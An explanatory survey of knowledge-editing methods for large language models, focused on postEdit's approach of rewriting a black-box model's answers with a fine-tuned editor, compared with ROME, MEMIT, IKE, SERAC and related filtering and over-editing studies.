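# Rewriting a language model's answers to reflect a new fact, as an alternative to editing its weights

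## Changing a fact in the answer, the prompt or the weights

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a large language model's output without retraining the model or disturbing its answers about other things. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Many editing methods alter the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives its original answer and the new fact to a second model, the editor, which rewrites only the parts of the answer that depend on that fact. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced a system of this kind, called postEdit, in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*. The work appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2025 as *Assessing and Post-Processing Black Box Large Language Models for Knowledge Editing*.

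One item in their test data asks which constellation the star cluster NGC 6604 belongs to. The base model (the model that writes the original answer, here ChatGPT) correctly answers Serpens, and the edit replaces this with a false answer, Andromeda. Test sets for knowledge editing often use false facts on purpose because a model may already have learned a true one, in which case a correct answer would not show that the edit had worked.

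### The edit and its scope

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (NGC 6604, "belongs to the constellation", Serpens). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. Song and colleagues write this as (s, r, o → o*). In this example, o is Serpens and o* is Andromeda.

An edit should change the answers only to questions whose correct answer it affects. These questions are in scope, and all others are out of scope. Rewording a question doesn't change its scope, so "Which constellation is NGC 6604 in?" and "Where in the sky would one find NGC 6604?" are both in scope. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, also include questions that take some reasoning, which they call hard in-scope cases. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, then "True or false: Theresa May is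 the UK PM" is in scope, although the correct answer, "false", contains neither name. A hard out-of-scope case only appears to be affected by the edit. For example, the Eagle Nebula also lies in Serpens, but the answer about its constellation must stay the same.

The scope of an edit is less settled than the notation suggests. Song and colleagues define it by subject and relation, so it covers the different ways of asking for the same object. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes every question whose answer logically depends on the fact, and requires answers about unrelated facts to match the unedited model's exactly. This wider definition is closer to what a user would want, but it has no obvious boundary. If NGC 6604 were in Andromeda, its coordinates would be different, and so would the months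 when it is easiest to see. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and use their training examples to set the boundary.

### Four places to make the change

The model uses its weights to turn a user's prompt into an answer. Andromeda can be introduced by changing the prompt, the weights or the answer, or by bypassing the model.

Weight editing works inside. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presented ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one middle layer. They treat the matrix as a store of keys and values: a vector that encodes the subject goes in as the key, and a vector that encodes what the model has learned about the subject comes out as the value. For the star cluster, ROME would read off the key k* that the layer computes at the end of the name "NGC 6604" and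 search for a value v* that makes Andromeda the likeliest continuation. It would then replace the matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the layer's old output. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, hence "rank one". With it the layer returns exactly v* for k*, and its response to other keys shifts as little as possible.

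*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) scaled the idea up to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) traces the difference between ROME and MEMIT to one condition: ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT uses a least-squares fit, which has a direct solution for a whole batch. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds protection for old facts by multiplying the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, where K₀ holds the keys of the facts to preserve. In practice, K₀ comes from 100,000 Wikipedia triples and the calculation treats small eigenvalues as zero, so the guarantee is approximate and covers only facts that the sample represents.

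In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, proposed IKE (in-context knowledge editing) as an alternative to gradient-based editing, which requires a lot of computation as models grow. The prompt would give the base model the new fact and a set of demonstrations, short examples of how to handle such a fact, before the question about NGC 6604. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the three types that IKE uses. "Copy" demonstrations restate the new fact, "update" demonstrations paraphrase the question before introducing it, and "retain" demonstrations refer to something related that should not change. Song and colleagues used 32 demonstrations when they ran IKE. This text takes up room in the prompt, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing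 Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect with a much shorter prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues' system, SERAC, bypasses the base model for questions that its edits cover. It keeps the edits in a list, and a small classifier estimates, for each one, the probability that a question falls within that edit's scope. If the highest estimate reaches 0.5, a substitute model writes the answer from the question and that one edit. Otherwise the base model answers. With the Andromeda edit in the list, the substitute would write its own answer without using the base model's sentence about Serpens.

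postEdit starts from that sentence. The question goes to the base model without any mention of the edit, and the answer about Serpens comes back. A retriever then finds the stored edit most similar to the question, and the editor, a smaller model that Song and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose, receives the question, the edit and the original answer. For an in-scope question it writes a revised answer, which in this case should be the same sentence with Andromeda in place of Serpens. For an out-of-scope question it should return a retain signal, a special output meaning "no change", and the user then gets the original answer word for word.

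The paper also compares the outputs of three of these methods on an edit that changes Marcel Maupi's nationality from French to Italian. The original answer was "Marcel Maupi was a French national." IKE produced "Italian." SERAC produced "Marcel Maupi was Italian." postEdit produced "Marcel Maupi was an Italian national." All three outputs include the new fact, but only postEdit's keeps the original phrasing, because IKE and SERAC don't have the original answer to work from. This is a single example chosen by the people who built postEdit, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on average.

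| Where the change happens | Methods | Access needed | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | The model's parameters and internal activations | The prompt; other answers, as far as the edit avoids side effects |
| Prompt | IKE | The text that goes into the model | The weights |
| Substitute model | SERAC | The incoming question, and a way to pass it on to the base model | The weights, the prompt, and every answer that the classifier leaves to the base model |
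| Finished answer | postEdit | The question and the text of the answer | The weights, the prompt, out-of-scope answers, and the parts of in-scope answers that do not depend on the fact |

The last column gives the aim of each method. How often the methods achieve it is a matter for experiment.

Much of the literature uses a coarser division, between methods that modify parameters and methods that preserve them. Fang and colleagues use it, as does *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which classes IKE as preserving parameters and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as modifying them. The division is sound, but it groups IKE with postEdit despite a difference that matters to some users. Unlike postEdit, IKE has to send the edit to the base model, and so to whoever runs it.

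### Black-box models

Song and colleagues call a model "black-box" if it gives its users only text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their models on their own machines and sell access through an interface, which customers use to send questions and read the replies.

Weight editing needs more access than that. ROME has to read the activations inside a layer to find the key, use the model's probabilities to find the value, and then overwrite a matrix. The customer can do none of this. The model's owner could, but changing shared weights would affect every other customer, so it is a poor way to give one firm its own facts in its product. Song and colleagues have such a firm in mind, one that builds a service on someone else's model and may hold data it would rather not share with the model's owner. The standard tests of weight editing cannot be used here either, because they compare the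 probabilities of the old and new objects before and after the edit, which a black-box model does not expose.

IKE, SERAC and postEdit need only text, so they work with both closed and open models. Song and colleagues point out that rewriting applies equally well to open models, and one of the base models in their experiments, LLaMA2-70B-chat, has weights that anyone can download.

### From correcting errors to imposing a fact

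The idea of correcting a finished text came to knowledge editing from work on factual errors. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a corrector that reads a machine-written news summary alongside its source article and rewrites the summary to agree with the article. In one case, a summary mentioned France's memorial day where the article had Israel's, and the corrector changed only the country. Cao and colleagues trained it on good summaries in which they had swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns. On new artificial errors of the same kind, it restored the reference summary exactly in 62% of cases. Editors trained on artificial errors may do much worse on real ones. On real summaries from other systems, this corrector fixed only 11 of the 62 that contained errors, and it introduced errors into 5 of the 441 that had been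 correct.

Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, dropped the assumption that the right source is already at hand. Their system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, masks the words in a claim that seem to affect whether it is true, and fills the gaps using the evidence. They required a correction to be intelligible, to be supported by the evidence, and to address the actual mistake. The last requirement rules out changing "France is in South America" to "France is a republic", which the evidence supports but which doesn't correct the location. Their best system trained without example corrections fixed 24% of claims using retrieved evidence. A system trained with example corrections and given the right evidence fixed 69%.

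*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to the output of language models. It generates questions about each part of a passage, searches the web for each question, and checks whether the passage and the evidence imply the same answer. It edits the passage only if they disagree. In one example from its instructions, a passage on the nasal cycle states that the nose switches nostrils every 45 minutes, an article gives about two hours, and the revision changes only that figure. RARR also discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

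Song and colleagues cite all three as forerunners, and postEdit likewise uses outside information to make a small repair to a finished text. The earlier systems treat that information as evidence and leave the text alone if the two agree, whereas postEdit treats it as an instruction. The edit is a bare triple with no supporting passage, and the editor has to carry it out wherever it applies, whether or not it is true. The two approaches would have opposite effects on the NGC 6604 answer. If RARR received an answer that placed the cluster in Andromeda, it would presumably find Serpens on the web and change the answer back.

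RARR can make an answer wrong, because it would copy an error from a bad web page. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own work because a claim can match its source and still be wrong. A closer precedent for postEdit is work by Shah and colleagues from 2020, which Thorne and Vlachos extended. Shah and colleagues took a short claim as given and altered a Wikipedia passage to fit it, assuming that the two always conflict. postEdit cannot assume a conflict, because its retriever returns the nearest edit even when that edit has nothing to do with the question, so it needs the retain signal.

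An imposed fact can also contradict what the models learned in training. When Song and colleagues ran IKE on LLaMA2-70B-chat, such conflicts often made the model refuse to answer on the basis of the edit. Rewriting avoids this at the base model, which never receives the edit, but moves the conflict to the editor. The editor must write that NGC 6604 is in Andromeda, even though its training data may well have placed it in Serpens. True updates cause the same trouble, because a fact that is new to the world is missing from both models' training data. They can also go out of date. The edit that made Boris Johnson prime minister was accurate when Mitchell and colleagues published it in June 2022, but he left office that September. None of these methods checks whether an edit is still true, so the people who maintain the edits have to.

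## Storing new facts and deciding which questions they affect

Adding a fact to postEdit means adding a line of text to its edit memory, which stores all edits currently in force. In Song and colleagues' data, the line for NGC 6604 contains the question "Which constellation is NGC 6604 in?", the old answer, Serpens, and the new answer, Andromeda. The edit needs no training, so it takes effect at once, and deleting the line undoes it. When a user later asks a question, the system has to find an edit that might be relevant and decide whether it applies.

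### Finding the nearest edit

postEdit's retriever uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model. Such a model turns a sentence into a vector (here 384 numbers) in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever encodes the question x and every edit eᵢ in the memory, takes the dot product of the two vectors as their similarity, and passes on the edit with the highest value:

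i* = argmaxᵢ sim(x, eᵢ)

A user who asks "Which constellation does NGC 6604 belong to?" uses nearly the same words as the stored question, so that edit should rank first. The system can compute the edits' vectors in advance, so for each new question it only has to encode the question and multiply the resulting vector with the stored ones.

The formula always selects a stored edit, even when none is relevant to the question. The system must therefore also decide whether the retrieved edit applies.

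### A cutoff or the editor's judgement

The simplest rule is to apply the edit if the similarity reaches a fixed cutoff. Song and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.7 in their version of SERAC, after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the training data. postEdit has no cutoff. Its editor, a single model, decides whether the edit applies and rewrites the answer in the same pass. The editor is instructed to work the new fact into the answer if the fact "impacts the query or original response", and otherwise to output only the retain signal, the word "retain".

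Song and colleagues compared the two rules by replacing the editor's judgement with a SERAC-style cutoff and testing both versions on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts. The semantic editing scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure whether the final answer agrees in meaning with the edit or, for out-of-scope questions, with the original answer.

| Type of question | Editor decides | Cutoff decides |
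|---|---|---|
| In scope, original wording | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| In scope, rephrased | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| Out of scope | 99.4 | 96.3 |

With 500 questions of each type, the cutoff lost the equivalent of about 35 rephrased questions and 15 out-of-scope ones. A different cutoff would probably not have closed the gap, because a higher one would block more rephrased questions along with the out-of-scope ones, and a lower one would do the reverse. Embeddings measure closeness in topic and wording, while scope depends on whether the subject and the relation match. The out-of-scope question "Which constellation is the Eagle Nebula in?" may well be closer to the stored question than the rephrased one, "Where in the sky would one find NGC 6604?"

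This comparison is a little unfair to SERAC. The ablation shows that the editor beats a plain similarity cutoff, which is a weaker baseline than the trained classifier SERAC uses to decide which questions an edit affects. Mitchell and colleagues trained two versions of that classifier, one that encodes the question and the edit separately and another that reads them together.

*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares several scope rules. Its system puts the edit in the prompt instead of rewriting answers, but it also needs a scope rule. On CounterFact, where the out-of-scope questions ask the same thing about other subjects, a rule based on embedding similarity left only 49% of those questions alone, while checking whether the question contained the edited subject's name left 98% alone. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the name check left none of the out-of-scope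 questions alone and embedding similarity left 90% alone, because many of those questions in this experiment kept the subject and changed the relation.

The 49% is hard to compare with the 96.3 that Song and colleagues' cutoff achieved on the same dataset, because the experiments used different embedding models and different measures. Zhang and Huang also built a harder set of questions with misleading words, familiar subjects in new relations, and several subjects in one prompt. The name check made the right decision on 79% of these. A small neural network they trained on pairs of questions and edits, including deliberately difficult mismatches, was right on about 99%.

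### Adding a separate filter

Recent retrieval-based editing methods often retrieve several candidate edits and use a separate trained model to decide which ones apply to the question. *KEDAS* (Tang, Yang and Wu, 2025) stores each edit in six wordings: a question with its answer, a plain statement, three paraphrases, and a reversed form such as "1963 is the year JS 7.62 was made." It retrieves the four nearest entries with the same embedding model as postEdit. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, then discards the irrelevant ones. The most similar remaining entry goes into the prompt of a fine-tuned version of the base model. If no entries remain, the original base model answers without an edit in its prompt.

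Tang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and averaged the results over four datasets. The filter keeps out the wrong edits, since removing it lowered locality (the share of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same) from 86.2% to 53.8% but left the success rate on edited questions at 99.5%. The extra wordings mainly help the system find the right edit, since that success rate fell to 94.7% without them.

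Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) developed LightEdit in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. LightEdit retrieves five edits, then uses a classifier to assess each one together with the question and keeps those the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5. Removing this classifier cut locality on zsRE from 99.7% to 46.1%, a drop similar to the one in KEDAS. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same two-step process for questions about images.

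These filters need their own training data. Tang and colleagues trained their filter on the training portions of the datasets they tested on, and they list the system's heavy dependence on the filter as a limitation. The filters in KEDAS and LightEdit receive only the question and the edit, while postEdit's editor also receives the original answer.

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* presents DR-IKE, which also filters what it retrieves, but filters the demonstrations that accompany an edit in an IKE prompt rather than the stored edits. It uses a learned threshold to drop "retain" demonstrations that seem to contribute little. On CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the edit success rate from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged from 0.76 to 0.66.

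A follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, traces the loss to DR-IKE's training, which rewarded only successful edits and so taught the retriever to discard the protective examples. The new version also penalised changes to neighbouring facts and failures on paraphrases. On Llama-3.2-3B it preserved 63.4% of neighbouring facts, compared with 41.0% for DR-IKE, and had a slightly higher edit success rate. PostEdit's editor could similarly learn to change unrelated answers if its training rewarded rewriting and included no cases where the answer should stay the same.

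### What happens as the memory grows

As the memory grows, it becomes harder to decide whether a question is in scope and which edit applies to it. Adding an edit can raise an out-of-scope question's highest similarity score but never lower it, so more of these questions will pass a fixed cutoff. For an in-scope question, a new edit may outrank the right one. The editor can reject the wrong edit but can't retrieve another, so the user gets the old answer. If the retriever found the right edit for 95% of in-scope questions, even a perfect editor could update at most 95% of the answers.

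The usual tests in this field don't reveal this problem because they keep only one edit in memory at a time, so the retriever has nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues therefore also varied the size of the memory in an experiment on CounterFact. They compared IKE, SERAC and postEdit, and postEdit's editing and retention scores held up best. All three methods used the same retriever, so the advantage presumably came from what happened after retrieval, where IKE relied on the base model to recognise an irrelevant edit and SERAC relied on its cutoff.

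Locality can drop considerably when many edits are stored at once. Tang and colleagues tested KEDAS on LLaMA-2-7B-chat with one edit stored at a time and again with a whole test set stored. Locality fell from 96.3% to 91.0% on zsRE, with 1,304 edits, and from 99.4% to 76.3% on a set of 885 false facts from Wikidata. Some of the second drop may not be error, because a question unrelated to one edit can be in scope for another. Jung and colleagues reported steadier results for LightEdit, which still had a locality of 99.7% on zsRE and 97.8% on CounterFact after 1,000 edits. A memory of this size is therefore workable with a good filter, at least on questions like those in the benchmarks.

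### Answers that mention an edited fact in passing

Unlike most benchmark questions, users' questions often don't ask about the edited fact directly. In an invented example, the memory records that Raj Mehta has replaced Ann Bell as chief executive of Penhallow Foods. A user asks, "Which food companies are based in Leeds?" and the base model replies, "The largest is Penhallow Foods, run by Ann Bell." The question is out of scope in the usual sense, because the edit doesn't change which companies are in Leeds. But the answer contains a dependent span, which is text that must change if the edit is true.

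postEdit's editor might catch this if it received the right edit, since its instructions cover facts that affect the response as well as the question. The retriever, however, compares edits only with the question. In a large memory, it would probably return an edit about some other company in Leeds, and the editor would rightly send the retain signal. Ann Bell would stay in the answer.

One remedy is to search with the answer as well. A long answer covers many topics, and a single vector for all of it may not be close to any edit, so smaller pieces are better for searching. Systems that correct factual errors already work on this scale. RARR searches question by question, and EVER sentence by sentence. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) breaks the answer into atomic facts, statements small enough to check one at a time. In the invented example these would include "Penhallow Foods is based in Leeds"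 and "Ann Bell runs Penhallow Foods." RAC searches only once, using the user's request, and then checks each statement against the documents it found. That saves time but would fail here as postEdit does, since the request mentions neither the company nor its chief executive. It would be better to split the answer as RAC does and search the edit memory with each statement, since "Ann Bell runs Penhallow Foods" should be close to the stored edit.

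Searching an edit memory takes much less compute than searching the web, so the extra searches matter less than the extra chances of a false match. For an answer with ten statements, an editor would retrieve the nearest edit to each one, and most of those edits would be irrelevant. Li and Flanigan had a similar problem with answers that were already mostly right, because correcting every statement introduced new errors. They added a step that labels each statement as true, false or not mentioned in the documents, and RAC then corrects only the false ones. An editor that searched by statement would need a similar check before it changed anything.

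Searching the answer doesn't help if the base model has never connected the new fact with the question. Asked "Which company does Raj Mehta run?", the model may reply that it doesn't know, so neither the question nor the answer names Penhallow Foods. Also storing the fact in reversed wording could help. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an edit makes Aspasia the mother of Perseus, and KEDAS correctly names Perseus when asked for Aspasia's child. Questions that take several steps need more than reversed wording. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) describes splitting such a question into sub-questions and retrieving facts for each. EditCoT, which edits a model's chain of thought, retrieves facts for each reasoning step.

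### Answers that depend on two edits

Suppose Penhallow Foods has also moved from Leeds to York, and a user asks who runs the company and where it is based. Both edits apply, but the retriever returns only the one more similar to the question. The final answer might name Raj Mehta as the company's head and Leeds as its location, a combination that was never true.

The system could avoid this by retrieving several edits and keeping more than one. KEDAS retrieves four entries but uses only the best one that passes its filter, so it would fail in the same way as postEdit. LightEdit keeps every edit that passes its filter, so it could use both. Jung and colleagues found that retrieving one edit on zsRE worked nearly as well as retrieving five, and that retrieving ten brought no further gain. These results are probably weak evidence about the Penhallow question, because a typical zsRE question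 depends on a single fact.

postEdit's editor takes one edit at a time. It could run once for each relevant edit, with each pass starting from the previous pass's output. The retain signal would then have to mean "keep the latest version", or a later pass could undo an earlier one. Li and Flanigan criticise RARR's repeated revisions on the grounds that they can introduce errors, and the same risk would apply here. The alternative is to give the editor all the edits together, which would require training examples with several edits. It would also bring in the danger that *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* describes for prompts, where irrelevant or conflicting facts can spoil answers about other things.

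### Edits that contradict each other

In a last invented example, Raj Mehta replaces Ann Bell in March and Eva Costa replaces him in September. If nobody deletes the March edit, the memory contains two answers to the same question. Similarity scores don't depend on dates, so the two edits will score almost equally, and small differences in wording will decide which one the retriever returns. Retrieving several edits would reveal the conflict but not resolve it, and neither would a relevance filter, since both edits are relevant.

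Even the right edit may now cause trouble, because the editor has to replace a name that the edit doesn't mention. The edit records a change of chief executive from Raj Mehta to Eva Costa, but the base model's weights reflect neither this change nor the earlier one from Ann Bell to Mehta, so the model still answers "Ann Bell".

The best place to fix this is in the memory, before anyone asks a question. Because each edit has a subject and a relation, the system can look for an existing entry with the same pair and overwrite it, keeping Ann Bell as the old object and making Eva Costa the new one. KEDAS's update rule only adds entries, so it would have to be changed to find and delete all six wordings of the old edit. Matching pairs won't catch every conflict, since one entry may call the relation "chief executive" and another "is run by". Some relations, such as a country's official languages,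 can also properly have several objects. Someone still has to review those cases.

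## Rewriting only the parts of the answer that depend on the fact

postEdit's editor works from the edit, the question and the original answer. For the question about NGC 6604, the rewrite comes down to one word. Longer answers are harder, because they may repeat the old fact in different words or include details that were true only because of it.

### The editor's instructions

Song and colleagues wrote two instructions for this task, each for a different model. One is for GPT-4, which produces the example rewrites that the editor learns from. The instruction is to find every span of the original answer related to the old fact, change those spans to fit the new fact, and output only the edited answer. It doesn't include an option to leave the answer unchanged, because GPT-4 receives only in-scope questions.

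The other instruction tells the editor to work in a relevant fact or output "retain". It doesn't mention spans or ask the editor to keep the rest of the answer as it was, so the editor has to learn both behaviors from GPT-4's examples.

### Three kinds of dependent span

In the paper's examples, the parts of an answer that depend on the fact are the old object itself, other wordings of it, and statements that follow from it. The table compares postEdit's rewrites with what find-and-replace would have produced by swapping the old object for the new one.

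| Kind of span | Original answer | Find-and-replace | postEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old object itself | "a French national" | "a Italian national" | "an Italian national" |
| Another wording of it | "FIFA (Fédération Internationale de Football Association)" | "Avengers (Fédération Internationale de Football Association)" | "Avengers" |
| Another wording of it | "Common Lisp" | "Common JavaScript" | "JavaScript" |
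| A statement that follows from it | "Manchester, England" | "Bilbao, England" | "Bilbao, Spain" |

Even changing Marcel Maupi's nationality requires changing "a" to "an". The FIFA answer listed two bodies that the Football Association of Malaysia belongs to. postEdit replaced the whole FIFA entry, including the full name in brackets, and left the Asian Football Confederation unchanged. The Lisp answer described CLPython, a version of the Python programming language, and postEdit changed both mentions of Common Lisp.

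The Bilbao edit is about where the band I Am Kloot formed and doesn't mention England or Spain. To change "England" to "Spain", the editor had to detect that "England" depended on "Manchester" and use what it had learned in training about where Bilbao is.

A statement depends on the edit only if the edit rules it out. If the answer about Maupi had added that he was born in Marseille, that detail should stay, because an Italian national can be born there. Replacing Marseille with an Italian city would add a false detail that the edit doesn't require, even though it would make the answer seem more consistent.

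These few cases show that postEdit can handle each kind of span, but not how reliably. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measured reliability on a related task, changing one fact in a scientific manuscript. In one item, the edit cuts a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Some sentences in the manuscript give the number, some use the standard label "medium-scale", and others describe the size more loosely, as in "neither tiny nor sprawling". All of these sentences have to change. Manuscripts contained an average of 15.6 such dependent sentences.

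The five language models that Kruthof tested fixed nearly all the numbers and standard labels, but only between 14.8% and 70.5% of the looser descriptions. Find-and-replace can't fix any of the looser descriptions, but it still fixed 75% of the sentences in a test that mixed easy and hard ones, compared with 90% for the best language model. So most dependent sentences are easy to fix, and a language model is worth using for the rest.

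The manuscripts were synthetic and much longer than a typical chatbot answer, so an editor had more places to miss. But the pattern is common in real writing. Kruthof had a model check 199 recent papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks, and 74 contained descriptions that depended on a number in this way.

### Details that the new fact doesn't settle

In another of Song and colleagues' examples, the new fact is that Howard Glacier is in Europe, not Antarctica. Asked to name the continent, ChatGPT had answered Antarctica and added that the glacier was in "the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula". Find-and-replace would change "Antarctica" but not "Antarctic", so the answer would place the glacier both in Europe and on the Antarctic Peninsula. postEdit changed both words, and its answer places the glacier in Europe, in "the northern part of the continent".

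This removes the contradiction but adds a new claim. "Northern" described a position on an Antarctic peninsula in the original answer, but in the rewrite it places the glacier in northern Europe, which neither the edit nor the original answer supports. Song and colleagues present the case as a success, and their rules for human raters list leftover old facts and inconsistencies as faults, but not unsupported details.

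The editor can adapt a span like this to the new fact, replace it with something more general, or delete it. The right choice depends on how much of the detail follows from the new fact. In the Bilbao case, adapting is safe because the city determines the country.

Penhallow Foods, the invented company that moved from Leeds to York, illustrates all three options. Suppose the base model answers that its head office is "in Leeds, West Yorkshire, in a former mill beside the canal". The editor can change the county to North Yorkshire, where York is. If the county is uncertain, it can write "Yorkshire", which is true of both cities. It has to delete the mill and the canal, because the edit contains no information about the new building. Keeping "a former mill" and deleting only the canal would repeat the mistake in the Howard Glacier answer, which kept part of an old detail that then became a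 claim about the new place.

For Howard Glacier, adapting would mean naming a region of Europe, and the edit doesn't give one. The only general statement certain to be safe would repeat that the glacier is in Europe. The remaining option is deletion, which reduces the answer to "of Europe." SERAC gave exactly this answer to the same question. Song and colleagues criticise SERAC for losing the style of original answers, but here the shorter answer is better supported. The user asked only for the continent, so the deletion removes nothing they wanted.

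Neither of postEdit's instructions mentions deletion. GPT-4 has to "modify" the spans it finds, and the editor has to "incorporate" the new fact, so both are likely to replace the old detail with something new. Other systems make deletion an explicit option. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, describe a system for correcting machine translations that can mark a faulty span for deletion instead of giving a replacement. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes changing one finding in a medical case record with delete, add and replace operations. An editor given only a triple has to guess the new details or delete the old ones. An edit memory could also store a short supporting passage with each fact to supply the new details.

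### Changing too little and changing too much

An editor can miss text that depends on the edit or change text that doesn't (over-editing). Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, counted both kinds of error in structured data such as travel plans, invoices and project schedules. A user asked for one change, and the model had to update every other entry that depended on it. When given both the data and the conversation that produced it, the six models tested made exactly the right changes in 68% to 93% of cases. Most of their errors were missed entries.

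Kikuta also tried generating several sets of changes and combining them. Keeping only the changes found in every set made the results worse for all six models, because it discarded correct changes that were missing from some sets. Accepting any change found in at least one set brought in many needless ones. Having the model choose one complete set worked better than either rule. An editor for prose could similarly write several rewrites and pick one, but this would take several times the computation.

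Prose is easier to over-edit than structured data, because almost any sentence can be reworded. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gave models human-written essays from 2021 and asked only for grammar corrections, but the models still changed the meaning significantly. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models correcting Chinese professional writing also changed passages with no errors, often justifying the new wording as "more formal". With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.68 changes per 100 characters in passages that mixed language and factual errors, and 0.46 in passages with no errors.

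The retain signal prevents unwanted changes to out-of-scope answers, but not to in-scope ones. Once the editor classifies a fact as relevant, it rewrites the whole answer, and any sentence may change.

A cruder defence is to limit the size of the change. Gao and colleagues' RARR, for example, rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text. Such a limit would stop a complete rewrite, but it would also block some correct edits. Turning the FIFA entry into "Avengers" takes 51 single-character changes, more than half the length of that short answer, so it would exceed both of RARR's limits.

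### Telling the editor to preserve the text

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to change only the parts that depend on the fact. The best measurement of how well this works comes from code repair rather than prose. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions, inserted one or two small faults in each, and asked models to fix them. Because they had inserted the faults themselves, they knew the smallest possible repair. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed all the tests.

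They measured over-editing as excess edit distance:

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(smallest repair, faulty code)

Here d is the number of code tokens (names, operators and other symbols) that must change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of 0 means the model changed no more than it had to.

Zhu and colleagues first gave the models a plain request to fix and complete the function, then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 combinations of models and settings, the excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models that had over-edited most improved most. The excess for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, whose repairs were already small, barely changed. Training also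 reduced over-editing.

The instruction helped, but about two-thirds of the excess remained. It may also be risky in prose, in a way these tasks couldn't test. Their smallest repair never touched more than two lines, and the faults were separate, so fixing one didn't make another line wrong. In the Howard Glacier answer, though, changing the continent makes the next sentence wrong, and an editor told to keep as much as possible might keep the mention of the Antarctic Peninsula. A better instruction would tell postEdit to change everything that the new fact rules out and leave every other sentence as it stands. No one appears to have tested this wording.

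### Separating diagnosis from repair

Another remedy is to first identify which parts of the answer have to change, and then rewrite them. postEdit instructs GPT-4 to locate these spans first but to output only the finished answer, so nobody can check which spans it identified. RARR's editor writes down the span that needs changing before it writes the revision, and Gao and colleagues found that this helps it stay closer to the original text.

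Wang and Wu go further and give the two jobs to different models. Their system corrects translations of online shopping text. One model compares the translation with the source and lists the errors. For each error it gives the exact span, the type and severity, a short explanation and a suggested replacement. A second model receives the source, the translation and this list. Its instructions allow it to correct only the listed errors, and require it to keep everything else exactly as it is and to log each change with the error it addresses. Wang and Wu call these rules an edit contract.

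They compared this with a single model that finds and fixes the errors in one go. Claude Opus 4.5 found the errors in both versions. It also fixed them in the single-model version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed them in the two-model version. The scores below come from COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality that uses a reference translation.

| Translation from English into | No correction | One model | Two models |
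|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.39 | 89.38 | 89.93 |
| Chinese | 87.76 | 88.70 | 90.80 |
| Spanish | 83.01 | 89.59 | 90.93 |
| French | 87.19 | 90.83 | 90.81 |
| Italian | 87.36 | 91.25 | 91.05 |
| Japanese | 89.08 | 93.48 | 92.87 |

Correction helped in all six languages, but separating the jobs helped in only three. The edit contract doesn't seem to be the main source of the gains. Adding it to the prompt, together with a fuller guide to error types, raised the German score by 0.10 points and the Chinese score by 0.89. Adding examples of good translations from the same field then raised them by another 3.36 and 1.94. COMET-22 measures quality rather than how much of the text was left unchanged, so these scores can't confirm Wang and Wu's view that separation reduces needless rewording.

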